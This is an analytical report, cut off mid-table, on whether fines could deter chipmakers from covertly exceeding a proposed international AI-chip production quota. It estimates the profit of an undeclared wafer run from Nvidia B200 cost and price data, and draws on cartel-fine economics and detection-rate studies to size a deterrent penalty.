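# Can fines deter large chipmakers from breaking a production quota?

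## Chip quotas, and how a fine is meant to deter a breach

A chip production quota is a limit, set by international agreement, on the number of AI chips a manufacturer may produce in a given period. AI chips are processors specialised for training and running artificial intelligence systems, and developers of the largest systems need thousands of them at once. Some researchers who regard advanced AI as a danger want to limit how many of these chips are made worldwide, because hardware is easier to count and inspect than software. A quota could equally limit wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make many chips at a time, because factories count their output in wafers.

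No chip production quota appears to be in force. In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposed AI agreements, two of which included a cap on chip production. The closest existing laws are the export controls that the United States adopted in October 2022 and October 2023. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China by performance threshold and also cover some chipmaking machines. They limit who may buy chips, so a manufacturer that sells only to permitted buyers can make as many as its factories allow.

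A quota would give chipmakers an incentive to cheat that export controls alone do not. If supply shrinks while demand stays the same, chip prices rise, and a factory that secretly makes more than its share can sell the surplus at the higher price. Undeclared production above the quota is called a covert wafer run. Whether the threat of a fine can deter one depends on how much the run would earn, how likely the authorities are to catch it, and how much money a state can actually collect from the company.

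### Who makes an AI chip

An AI chip usually passes through several companies. A designer, most often Nvidia, draws up the circuits, owns the design and sells the finished product. A foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, produces the logic chip, the part that does the arithmetic. The most important foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic chip fast enough to keep it busy. A packager then joins logic and memory into one unit. Foundries print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

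Very few firms matter at each of these steps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and that probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory. For the packaging that frontier AI chips need, Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield. However, China has a growing domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

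This concentration affects what a breach would look like. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody today could build a secret factory able to make frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. The likely offender is therefore a known company with a lawful business, hiding extra wafers among permitted ones in a plant that inspectors already visit.

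Such a company would also need other firms to help, or at least not to ask questions. After the foundry makes the wafers, someone still has to supply the memory, package the chips and find buyers. For that reason, Scher and colleagues want monitoring to cover all these stages, from memory production to final assembly. They note that AI chips' large memory capacity distinguishes them from the smartphone chips made on some of the same production lines. The profit from a covert run would also be spread over several firms. The gain that a penalty has to outweigh, written G below, is the extra profit to everyone who takes part, and the foundry's share may be only a modest part of it.

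### Which proposals would cap output

The fullest text is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, restrict some research and track AI chips. Under Article VI, the coalition's Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits are meant to stop countries from building up so much capacity that one could leave the treaty and reach superintelligence before the others could react. Owners should still be able to replace ageing chips and expand modestly.

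This clause lets the Council set a cap but does not specify a figure. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would need consensus to set a cap, so either could block it. The cap would apply to total production, which the clause does not divide among factories. Until someone divides it, no company has a quota it could be fined for exceeding.

A separate paragraph of the same article halts AI chip production at any factory whose output the coalition cannot track, until tracking is possible. If monitoring proved impossible altogether, Scher and colleagues would consider a ban on all new AI chips, which would mean losing the useful work those chips would have done.

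Small leaks matter under this treaty because it would require any set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors to be kept in a monitored facility. One wafer carries dozens of chips, so a single undeclared wafer could yield enough packaged chips for an unmonitored cluster above that limit.

No article in the draft provides a fine for a company that makes too many chips. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, up to and including sabotage and military strikes. These measures target countries or efforts to build superintelligence. The only clause on penalties for domestic offenders, in Article IX, covers researchers and organisations that carry out restricted research. It requires each state to punish them severely enough to be "a sufficient deterrent".

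*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas in its "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop dangerous training runs by cutting off computing power. Countries or blocs such as the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would allocate quotas to their own manufacturers and coordinate them through an international agreement. The quotas are modelled on those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets each year for controlled substances and on the output targets of the oil exporters' group OPEC. A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a set threshold and would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would check against factory output and shipping data.

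Al Ramiah and colleagues list penalties for companies that exceed a quota or falsify data, including fines or civil penalties, loss of the production licence, a blacklist that cuts the company off from lithography machines and design software, and exclusion from public contracts or regulated markets. They don't give an amount for the fine or a method for calculating it. The non-monetary penalties look much heavier. Losing access to lithography machines would hurt a foundry more than paying a fine, though it would also hurt the foundry's customers and their governments.

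A third approach is to stop production entirely. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI computing hardware. They also mention factory inspections to check that a plant makes no more than a maximum number of chips. Their ratings of how ready these measures are suggest that a quota is harder to verify than a halt. They see no technological hurdle to shutting down a factory in a way that outsiders can verify, for example by satellite imagery and electricity monitoring. They rate inspecting a working factory only "medium", meaning it needs significant effort before real-world use. A factory making 5 percent too many chips looks much like one that is keeping to its quota.

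The rest of the technical literature mostly omits punishment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover only verification and list enforcement among the topics they leave out. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an AI agreement into its rules, the institutions that enforce them and penalise violations, and the technical means of checking compliance. They analyse only the technical means, and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. The literature therefore contains fairly detailed ideas about how to count wafers but almost nothing on how much a company should pay for making too many.

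### From a treaty to a fine

A treaty binds the states that join it, but it does not normally allow an international body to fine a company. For companies to be fined, each state has to pass a national law that defines the offence, sets a maximum penalty and gives an agency the power to enforce it. Scher and colleagues give two American precedents. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department issued regulations to make American firms comply. After the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban substances that destroy the ozone layer.

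Under a chip quota, then, a chipmaker's own government would most likely be responsible for fining it. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic position makes it doubtful that it could sign such a treaty as an ordinary member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could bring inspectors into TSMC's plants, but a fine would still need a Taiwanese statute, or the law of another country where TSMC has assets or customers.

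The European Union is the main exception to the rule that only states fine firms. The European Commission can fine companies directly, up to 10 percent of yearly turnover in competition cases. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, as evidence that a well-resourced authority can make even the biggest technology firms comply. Among the bottleneck companies, though, only ASML is based in the EU, and it makes chipmaking machines rather than chips.

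### The deterrence test

Suppose a company cares only about money and weighs a covert run as it would any other investment. It expects to gain G if it goes ahead. With some probability p, the authorities discover the run, prove it and impose a fine F. On average, then, the company pays p times F, and the run is a bad bet only if

p × F > G.

Suppose a production run that breaches the quota would earn $5 billion, and the probability of a penalty, p, is 0.5. A $6 billion fine would fail to deter the company, even though it exceeds the gain. Half the time the company keeps the $5 billion, and half the time it pays the fine and loses $1 billion overall, so its average profit is $2 billion. Only a fine above $10 billion turns the average into a loss.

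The detection probability p depends on prosecution and settlement as well as inspection. An inspector may notice a discrepancy that a prosecutor cannot prove, and a prosecutor may win a case that a government then settles for a small sum. Either outcome lowers p and so raises the fine needed to meet the test. Barnett and colleagues' rating of factory inspections suggests that nobody should assume p is close to 1 for a plant that is lawfully running day and night.

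Real companies do not decide by calculation alone. Managers may fear prison or the loss of customers and comply even when cheating would be profitable, while a firm that expects its own government to protect it may cheat even when the calculation is against it. The test is still the right place to begin, because a quota that only works on firms with scruples gives the other parties to an agreement little assurance.

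### Why the fine may fall short

G is large because of scarcity rent, the part of a chip's price above its cost that exists only because supply is limited. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. If a quota raised the price to a hypothetical $51,000 per chip and the production cost did not change, the additional $20,000 would be scarcity rent. A stricter quota would probably increase this rent, so a limit that does more to slow AI development also makes evasion more profitable. A complete moratorium would presumably push the price of a smuggled chip highest, but any running production line would then be evidence of a breach.

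F has three limits, one of which is the company's ability to pay. Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay everything it owes, and the economist Steven Shavell modelled how this weakens deterrence. If a court can reach only $3 billion of a company's assets, fines of $10 billion and $50 billion would both cost it $3 billion. In the example above, its expected penalty would then be $1.5 billion, against a gain of $5 billion.

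The legal ceiling is the largest fine the statute allows, regardless of what the company could afford. Legislators usually set it for ordinary offences, which bring in less than $5 billion.

The last limit is how large a fine authorities are willing to impose and collect in practice. A government that depends on one foundry for its chips has reasons to avoid crippling it, and a company that knows this will take the threat of a large fine less seriously. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024, for failing to check its customers properly, as a sign that regulators can be serious. A bank's compliance failures are only loosely comparable to a breach of a chip quota, and the $10 billion fine needed in the example is more than seven times as large. The lowest of the three limits sets the largest fine that a chipmaker has reason to fear.

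## Estimating what a covert wafer run would earn

The gain from a covert wafer run, G, is the number of AI chips that the extra wafers yield multiplied by the profit on each one. Outsiders can estimate both, because analysts have worked out roughly what Nvidia's chips cost to make and what buyers pay for them. The inputs below are published estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. The totals are this report's own calculations from those inputs, so an error in any input carries through.

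### From a wafer to finished chips

The calculation uses Nvidia's B200, an accelerator (a finished AI chip, including its memory) that began shipping in late 2024. The newer B300 was outselling it by late 2025, but the B200's costs are better documented. Each B200 contains two logic dies, pieces of silicon that each carry one circuit and measure about 800 square millimetres.

Rectangles that large waste a lot of space at the edge of a round wafer. A standard approximation for how many fit is

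dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

where d is the wafer's usable diameter and S is the area of one die. The subtraction removes the incomplete dies at the rim. Wafers are 300 millimetres across, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that the outer 3 millimetres are unusable. With d at 294 millimetres, the formula gives 85 minus 23, or 62 dies.

Epoch AI estimates that 40 to 70 percent of those dies work for the B200, with a yield of 60 percent most likely. At 60 percent, a wafer gives about 37 good dies, enough for 18 or 19 accelerators. As a check, dividing Epoch's wafer price of $17,000 by 18.6 accelerators gives a logic cost of $914 each, close to Epoch's figure of $900.

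Packaging failures reduce output further, because the manufacturer cannot recover the logic dies or memory from a failed package. Epoch models the packaging yield at 65 to 95 percent. At the midpoint of 80 percent, a wafer produces about 15 finished accelerators.

### From chips to dollars

A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The largest item is the memory, at $2,900, followed by packaging at $1,100, packaging failures at about $1,000 and the logic dies at $900. The remaining $500 or so covers the circuit board, power components and assembly. Epoch leaves out research, software and sales costs, which suits an estimate of G because a covert run does not add to what the designer has already spent developing the chip.

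The selling price is less certain, since Nvidia seems to have stopped publishing list prices for its flagship AI products after 2020. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. He later said prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell the chip alone, Tom's Hardware reported. Most B200s are sold in racks of 72. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data estimates a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per accelerator, after allowing for the other equipment in a rack. A price of $35,000 fits both ranges, though the evidence for it runs only to late 2025.

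At that price, each accelerator earns $28,600 and each wafer about $429,000, which is 25 times what the wafer itself costs. Earning the $5 billion in the example would take about 175,000 accelerators, or 11,700 wafers. The table repeats the calculation at double and triple the price, keeping the manufacturing cost at $6,400.

| Price per accelerator | Profit per accelerator | Profit per wafer | Accelerators for $5 billion | Wafers for $5 billion |
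|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | $28,600 | $429,000 | 175,000 | 11,700 |
| $70,000 | $63,600 | $954,000 | 79,000 | 5,200 |
| $105,000 | $98,600 | $1.48 million | 51,000 | 3,400 |

The estimate for the B300 is similar. Epoch puts the chip's price at $38,000 to $49,000, and its extra memory adds about $1,400 to the cost. If it needs as much silicon as the B200, about 9,300 wafers would earn $5 billion.

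### A small share of TSMC's output

All of these quantities are tiny compared with TSMC's output. TSMC reported shipping 15.0 million wafers in 2025, counting smaller wafers by their 300-millimetre equivalent, and 11,700 is less than 0.1 percent of that. By the third quarter of 2026 it was shipping 4.5 million wafers a quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). At that rate, it ships 11,700 wafers in less than six hours.

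Most of that output comes from older processes that cannot make a B200, so a fairer comparison is with the 5-nanometre family, which includes the process used for the B200. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for this family add up to about 2.2 million wafers in 2025. The covert run would be 0.5 percent of that, or about two days' production.

A quota would apply only to AI chips, so the run looks larger when compared with AI chip production alone. Epoch AI estimates that the four biggest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 10 percent of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, or roughly 380,000, though it gives a share of 12 percent on another page. A run of 11,700 wafers would be an overrun of about 3 percent on the lower figure. At triple the price, an overrun of less than 1 percent would earn the same $5 billion. Both percentages would be higher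 if the quota were far below 2025 output.

Nobody could detect such a run from financial data. Epoch estimates TSMC's wafer shipments by dividing its revenue by an estimated price per wafer, and compares its results for the 3-nanometre process with those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. In each quarter of 2025, the two estimates differ by between 15,000 and 32,000 wafers. Even the smallest gap is larger than the whole covert run, so inspectors would need counts from inside the factory.

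### How a cap raises the price

How much a quota raises prices depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Call it ε, and let q be the quantity the cap allows as a share of what buyers would have bought at the old price. If ε is the same at every price, then

new price = old price × (1/q)^(1/ε).

If a cap halves supply, the price doubles when the elasticity of demand is 1. It quadruples when the elasticity is 0.5, because buyers are reluctant to go without, and rises by only 41 percent when the elasticity is 2, because many buyers give up or find a substitute. The same formula can be used to calculate how large a cut would produce the higher prices used above.

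| Elasticity of demand | Cut in supply that doubles the price | Cut in supply that triples the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 89% |

The cut is measured against what buyers would want in that year, so a quota that froze production would tighten as demand grew. If demand at the old price doubled while output stayed the same, q would fall to 0.5. Demand already exceeds supply with no quota in force. In October 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the gap was still large, that customers were still raising their requests, and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (Zheng 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

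There seems to be no measured price elasticity of demand for AI chips. The nearest evidence is how the largest buyers responded to higher component prices. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* notes that Microsoft's $190 billion spending plan for its 2026 financial year included about $25 billion for higher component prices, and that Meta raised its 2026 plan by $10 billion for the same reason. Total spending rises with price only when elasticity is below 1, so these plans are weak evidence that elasticity is low and that a production cap would raise prices steeply. Demand for AI was growing anyway, and the companies might have spent more even at the old prices.

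The shortage of Nvidia's H100 in 2023 suggests a smaller effect. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's partners sold the chip for $30,000 to $40,000 at peak demand. Epoch AI estimates that the average price of an H100 or its successor, the H200, fell from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. The shortage price was therefore only a fifth higher than the later one, and some of the fall must reflect the arrival of better chips. Restricted chips have sometimes sold for more. Epoch cites a report of street prices between $35,000 and $69,000 for the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, but considers the top of that range almost certainly unrepresentative. A strict quota could plausibly double or triple prices, but nobody has yet observed such a rise for a flagship AI chip.

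A shortage can sharply raise memory makers' profits. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), Samsung Electronics forecast that its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 would be more than 780 percent higher than a year earlier, or almost nine times as much. Not all of that increase can be attributed to the shortage, because Samsung also sells phones and many other products, and the forecast doesn't separate higher prices from higher sales.

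Profits can grow much faster than prices because costs stay roughly the same. A product that costs $80 to make and sells for $100 earns $20. If the price doubles, it earns $120, six times as much. The effect is smaller for Nvidia's chips because their margins are already so wide. Doubling the price of a B200 multiplies the profit by 2.2.

TSMC has benefited less from the same boom, with net profit in that quarter up 69 percent from a year earlier. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* put the company's price increases for the second half of 2026 at around 5 to 10 percent, though reports conflict on the exact size. By raising prices this cautiously, TSMC leaves most of the value of scarcity to the companies that sell the finished chips.

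### Who keeps the gain

If the foundry received its usual $17,000 for each covert wafer, its earnings would depend on its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. TSMC's was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. At that margin the foundry would keep about $11,300 per wafer, or $132 million on 11,700 wafers, which is less than 3 percent of the $5 billion. Even if the wafers cost nothing to make, it would keep only about $200 million. If chip prices tripled, the run would take just 3,400 wafers, and the foundry would keep $38 million at the 66.4 percent margin.

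The foundry might even gain nothing if its production lines are full, because each covert wafer would replace one that a lawful customer would have bought at a similar price. TSMC puts its 2025 capacity above 17 million wafers, about 2 million more than it shipped, but most of the spare capacity is probably in older processes, because customers are queuing for the newest ones. A foundry would also risk its other business. AI accelerators brought TSMC a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, according to the earnings call published by SemiWiki, so more than four fifths came from other products, whose buyers need a reliable supplier.

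At its usual price, a foundry has little reason to cheat. The designer or reseller that sells the finished accelerator has much more reason to, because it keeps the difference between $6,400 and $35,000. If the seller paid the foundry $200,000 per wafer instead of $17,000, the foundry would receive an extra $2.1 billion and the seller would still keep about $2.9 billion.

G covers the whole group because its members can make side payments like this. A fine based on the foundry's own $132 million would look harsh next to its normal earnings from those wafers, but the seller could reimburse the foundry many times over. As long as the group's combined gain exceeds its combined expected penalties, the members can divide the money so that each is better off. Memory makers and packagers could demand a share too, since the accelerator is worthless without their parts.

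Counting the whole group also makes G slightly larger than the seller's profit. The $6,400 cost includes the foundry's and the memory makers' profit margins, which are costs to the seller but gains to the group. Adding the foundry's $132 million profit raises G by less than 3 percent. The memory makers' margin could add more, but their total revenue from the memory in 175,000 accelerators would be only about $500 million.

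The designer's own gain depends on how many chips it already sells lawfully, because the extra supply slightly lowers the price of those chips too. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products at $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, or about $148 billion a year. If a covert run added 3 percent to supply over a year and elasticity were 1, the price would fall by about 3 percent. Nvidia would then lose about $4.4 billion on its lawful sales, which would cancel most of the $5 billion.

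A reseller or small designer has a stronger motive to cheat because it has few lawful sales to lose. The price effect also disappears if the official price is below what buyers would pay, because the extra chips then go to customers already waiting at that price. Wei's account of unmet demand suggests this was the case in October 2026. A dominant designer could therefore gain a great deal from cheating during a shortage with stable prices, but much less once prices had risen to match a quota.

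Sometimes the buyer keeps the gain by using the chips itself. Google and Amazon, for example, design accelerators for their own data centres. If one of them obtained covert chips, investigators would find no suspicious revenue from sales, and the best measure of the gain would be the market price of equivalent chips minus the cost of making them. Even that could be too low, because an AI developer desperate for computing power might value the chips above the market price.

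### What changes the estimate most

The selling price matters most. In the first table, tripling it cuts the number of wafers needed by about 70 percent. A covert seller might have to accept less than the market price. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require large groups of chips to stay in monitored facilities, so undeclared accelerators would need false papers or a buyer willing to hide them. If such buyers paid half of $35,000, the profit per accelerator would fall to $11,100 and the run would need about 30,000 wafers.

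The number of wafers needed for $5 billion also depends heavily on yields. A wafer produces 8 accelerators at the bottom of Epoch's ranges for both dies and packaging, and almost 21 at the top. If the cost per accelerator stays the same, the run would take about 21,700 wafers at the low yields and 8,500 at the high ones. Yields for a new design usually improve with experience, so a covert run late in a chip's life would take fewer wafers than one just after launch.

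Manufacturing costs make little difference to the estimate. Epoch's range for the B200 is $5,700 to $7,300, which changes the result by about 3 percent either way. Wafer prices also have little effect. TrendForce relayed reports that 3-nanometre wafers sell for $25,000 to $27,000, above Epoch's $20,000, but if a B200 wafer cost $27,000 instead of $17,000, each accelerator would cost less than $700 more. Memory is the largest component cost, and Epoch AI found that its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025. If its price tripled, the profit per accelerator would fall to about $21,000, and earning $5 billion would take about 15,600 wafers.

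Finding enough memory and packaging could be harder than paying for them. The 175,000 accelerators would need about 34 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Including the memory lost in failed packages, that is worth around $630 million, nearly 2 percent of the 2025 market. The accelerators would also need roughly 11,000 of TSMC's advanced-packaging wafers, close to 2 percent of the year's supply. Both shares are more than three times the run's share of 5-nanometre wafers.

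There was also little spare memory or packaging capacity for a covert run to use. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers took 97 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2025, and 84 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging. A covert run would probably have to divert memory from a lawful customer, who would notice the missing delivery, or from a designer that was part of the scheme. Packaging looks somewhat easier to obtain, although TSMC would have to do the work or ignore someone else doing it.

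Stockpiling could get around the memory problem. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported around 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect. Epoch values these at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, at least twice the cost of the memory for the covert run. They were probably an older type than the B200 uses. Companies that expected a quota could stockpile memory in the same way, and would then have to hide only the wafers and the packaging.

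## Calculating the fine that would cancel the gain

Dividing both sides of the deterrence test, p × F > G, by p gives the smallest payment that deters:

F > G / p.

The division makes up for the runs that go unpunished. If authorities penalise one run in five and each run earns $5 billion, the penalty for that one run has to cancel the $25 billion gained from all five.

F here means everything the company hands over because of the breach, including the profit itself. Some legal systems confiscate the profit separately and then add a fine. A company that authorities catch then loses G plus the fine, so the test becomes p × (G + fine) > G, which rearranges to

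fine > G × (1 − p) / p.

The table applies both formulas to the $5 billion example. Dollar figures in the table and the rest of this section are calculated from that hypothetical run unless a source is named.

| Detection probability p | Total payment needed, G / p | Confiscated gain | Fine needed on top, G × (1 − p) / p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $5.6 billion | $5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 0.5 | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
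| 0.2 | $25 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.1 | $50 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |

Confiscating the profit separately from the fine doesn't make the penalty easier to afford, because the company pays the same total. It helps only if the law caps the fine but not the confiscation. Confiscation alone cancels the expected gain only if the company is certain to be caught (p = 1), because a company that loses only its profit ends up no worse off than if it had obeyed.

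A small increase in the probability of detection, p, reduces the fine needed most when p is low. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the fine needed by $25 billion, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts it by only $0.7 billion.

The later a company pays, the larger the payment must be. If a company can earn 8 percent a year on its money and pays five years after the production run, a $10 billion payment costs it the same as paying about $6.8 billion at the time of the run. The delayed payment would have to be about $14.7 billion to cost as much as $10 billion paid at the time of the run.

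Overconfidence has a similar effect. Wouter Wils, a European Commission official, argued in *Optimal Antitrust Fines* (2006) that would-be offenders tend to overestimate the gain and underestimate their chance of being punished. He also doubted that anyone could measure the theoretically correct fine for a given offence and treated the theory as general guidance.

Other losses from being caught reduce the fine needed to cancel the company's gain. *Can Competition Fines Deter Infringers?* (Stelmokaitis, 2026) cites a conclusion by Karpoff and colleagues that reputational damage can cost a company over seven times the fine. That may not hold for a foundry like TSMC, whose customers have few other suppliers.

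### Gain or harm

The formulas above start from the offender's gain, but economists more often start from the harm. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), Polinsky and Shavell set the best fine at the harm divided by p, a rule they trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and Gary Becker in 1968. Such a fine works like a price, so a firm will pollute a river and pay the fine if avoiding the pollution would cost more than the harm. In this framework, society is better off when it does.

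That reasoning fits a quota poorly, because a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe should hold even for companies willing to pay to exceed it. Polinsky and Shavell note that if society gives no weight to the offender's gain, it will want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence, which requires a payment above G / p for every company that might cheat.

Harm-based fines have one large advantage, which Polinsky and Shavell (1993) demonstrated in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*. In their example, someone gains $1,000 from a harmful act, and the court estimates the gain at $950 and fines them that amount. Even if offenders are always caught, they keep $50, whether the harm was $2,000 or $200,000. A fine based on harm would have deterred the act even if the court had badly misjudged the harm.

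They then calculated the effect for a million people whose gains and harms ranged from $1 to $100. When the court could misjudge both gains and harms by up to $1, gain-based fines reduced social welfare (total gains minus total harms) by 32 percent from its best level, and harm-based fines reduced it by less than 1 percent. When the error about harm could reach $25, gain-based fines reduced it by 35 percent and harm-based fines by 4 percent.

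The gain from breaking a chip quota is quite likely to be underestimated, because it depends on a price that the quota itself changes. The 11,700 wafers that earn $5 billion at $35,000 per accelerator would earn about $11 billion at $70,000. With p at 0.5, a company facing a $10 billion payment calculated from the old price would expect a net gain of $6 billion.

Harm is even harder to estimate when it is a catastrophe that may never happen. If a covert run raised the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one in a thousand, the expected harm would be $100 billion, and with p at 0.5 the fine would be $200 billion. If it raised the chance by one in a hundred, the fine would be $2 trillion. No court would have the evidence to decide which figure was right.

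The choice between them would hardly matter, because few companies could pay either. According to Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey, when the harm divided by p exceeds the offender's wealth, the best available fine is all of that wealth. But under that fine, a manufacturer that has already made 100 wafers too many has nothing further to lose by making 10,000.

A better fine for breaking a quota would therefore be based on the gain, use a high estimate of the chip price to allow for error, and rise with the number of covert wafers. The size of the harm should instead influence how much governments spend on inspection. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, fines cost society nothing and inspections cost money, so the cheapest policy is a very high fine with a low chance of detection. Once the fine equals the offender's wealth, deterrence can increase only if the chance of detection rises, and greater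 harm justifies spending more on the inspections needed to raise it.

### How often authorities catch cartels

Nobody has measured p for a covert wafer run, because no quota exists. The best-studied comparison is cartels, groups of competitors that secretly agree to raise prices.

Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated the chance that an American price-fixing cartel would be caught in a given year, using a sample of indictments that the Department of Justice brought between 1961 and 1988. Their statistical model assumed that cartels form and end at random, and they inferred the detection rate from how many were caught and how long those had lasted. *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* (Allain, Boyer and colleagues, 2013) reports their estimate as at most 13 to 17 percent. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied the same type of model to every cartel that the European Commission had convicted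 since 1969 and estimated the chance at 12.9 to 13.3 percent.

How long cartels last is evidence of how often they are caught. In a simplified case where authorities caught 13 percent of cartels each year and nothing else ended them, the average cartel would last about 7.7 years. A shorter average would imply a higher detection rate.

These estimates are probably too high for cartels in general, because they cover only cartels that authorities eventually caught, and the undetected ones were presumably better hidden. According to Stelmokaitis's review, researchers still use figures between 10 and 33 percent and agree that the number of undetected cartels is unknown.

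Some of that spread arises because the figures measure different things. The range of 10 to 33 percent comes from older studies of the chance that authorities catch a cartel at any point in its life, while Bryant and Eckard's figure is for a single year. If the yearly chance is a, the chance over n years is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

A yearly chance of 13 percent becomes 24 percent over two years, 50 percent over five and 75 percent over ten.

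Confusing the annual chance of detection with the total chance could badly distort a chip fine. If inspectors had a 0.13 chance of discovering the run and only one year to do it, the payment needed to cancel a $5 billion gain would be $5 billion divided by 0.13, or about $38 billion. If they had the same chance in each of five years, because the chips and records still existed, the total chance would be about 0.5 and the payment would be about $10 billion.

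### Why a chip factory is different

Inspectors at a chip factory could plausibly detect violations at a much higher rate than 13 percent a year. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the probability of detection, p, rises with spending on enforcement, though with diminishing returns. Stelmokaitis cites a study by Gallo and colleagues that found better-funded authorities imposed more sanctions in criminal antitrust cases. A quota inspectorate would also have only a few plants to watch and could keep staff inside them, whereas a competition authority has to watch an entire economy.

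A covert production run also leaves more evidence than price-fixing, which cartel members can arrange in conversation. The chipmaker has to process extra wafers, obtain scarce memory and packaging, and deliver accelerators that someone will run for years, so investigators could discover the breach long after production ended.

Still, the chance that inspectors notice extra wafers is only part of p, because a violation must also be proved and punished. The cartel studies' figures already allow for the difficulty of proof, since they counted cases that ended in an indictment or conviction. If inspectors spot 90 percent of covert runs, prosecutors can prove 80 percent of those, and governments impose the full penalty in 70 percent of the proven cases, then p is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5, and the payment needed is $9.9 billion instead of $5.6 billion.

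A larger fine may also lower p. Polinsky and Shavell cite research suggesting that when the penalty is severe, juries convict less readily and offenders work harder to avoid detection. A government that raised the fine from $10 billion to $25 billion might therefore gain less deterrence than the formula predicts.

The parties to an agreement could measure the inspection part of p by having testers hide wafer runs and counting how many the inspectors found, but a small test would leave a lot of doubt. If inspectors found 18 out of 20 hidden runs, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Even if every detected run were successfully prosecuted, the payment needed for the $5 billion run would be between $5.1 billion and $7.3 billion.

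### The dispute over European cartel fines

Economists who broadly agree about p have reached opposite conclusions about whether fines are high enough. In *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, Monnier and Combe (2011) compared fines with estimated illegal gains in 64 European Commission decisions from 1975 to 2009, and judged the fines moderate whatever the probability of detection. According to Allain and colleagues, only one of the 64 reached the level that Monnier and Combe considered a deterrent. The American scholars John Connor and Robert Lande similarly think that fines must rise about fivefold, according to PYMNTS's *US Academics Say Cartel Fines Must Quintuple to Become Effective*.

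Allain and colleagues examined 121 fines on individual firms in Commission decisions from 2005 to 2010 and found that roughly 30 to 80 percent were large enough to deter, depending on the assumptions.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups treat time. According to Allain and colleagues, Monnier and Combe multiplied a cartel's extra yearly profit by the number of years it lasted, then divided by the yearly chance of detection. Allain and colleagues divided a single year's extra profit by that chance because they reasoned that a cartel member decides each year whether to continue. In their view, continuing adds one year's profit and one year's risk of the fine, while past profits have already been earned.

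If a chipmaker spreads the $5 billion run over five years, earning $1 billion a year with a 0.2 chance of detection each year, the chance that it is detected at least once in the five years is 0.67.

| Method | Calculation | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
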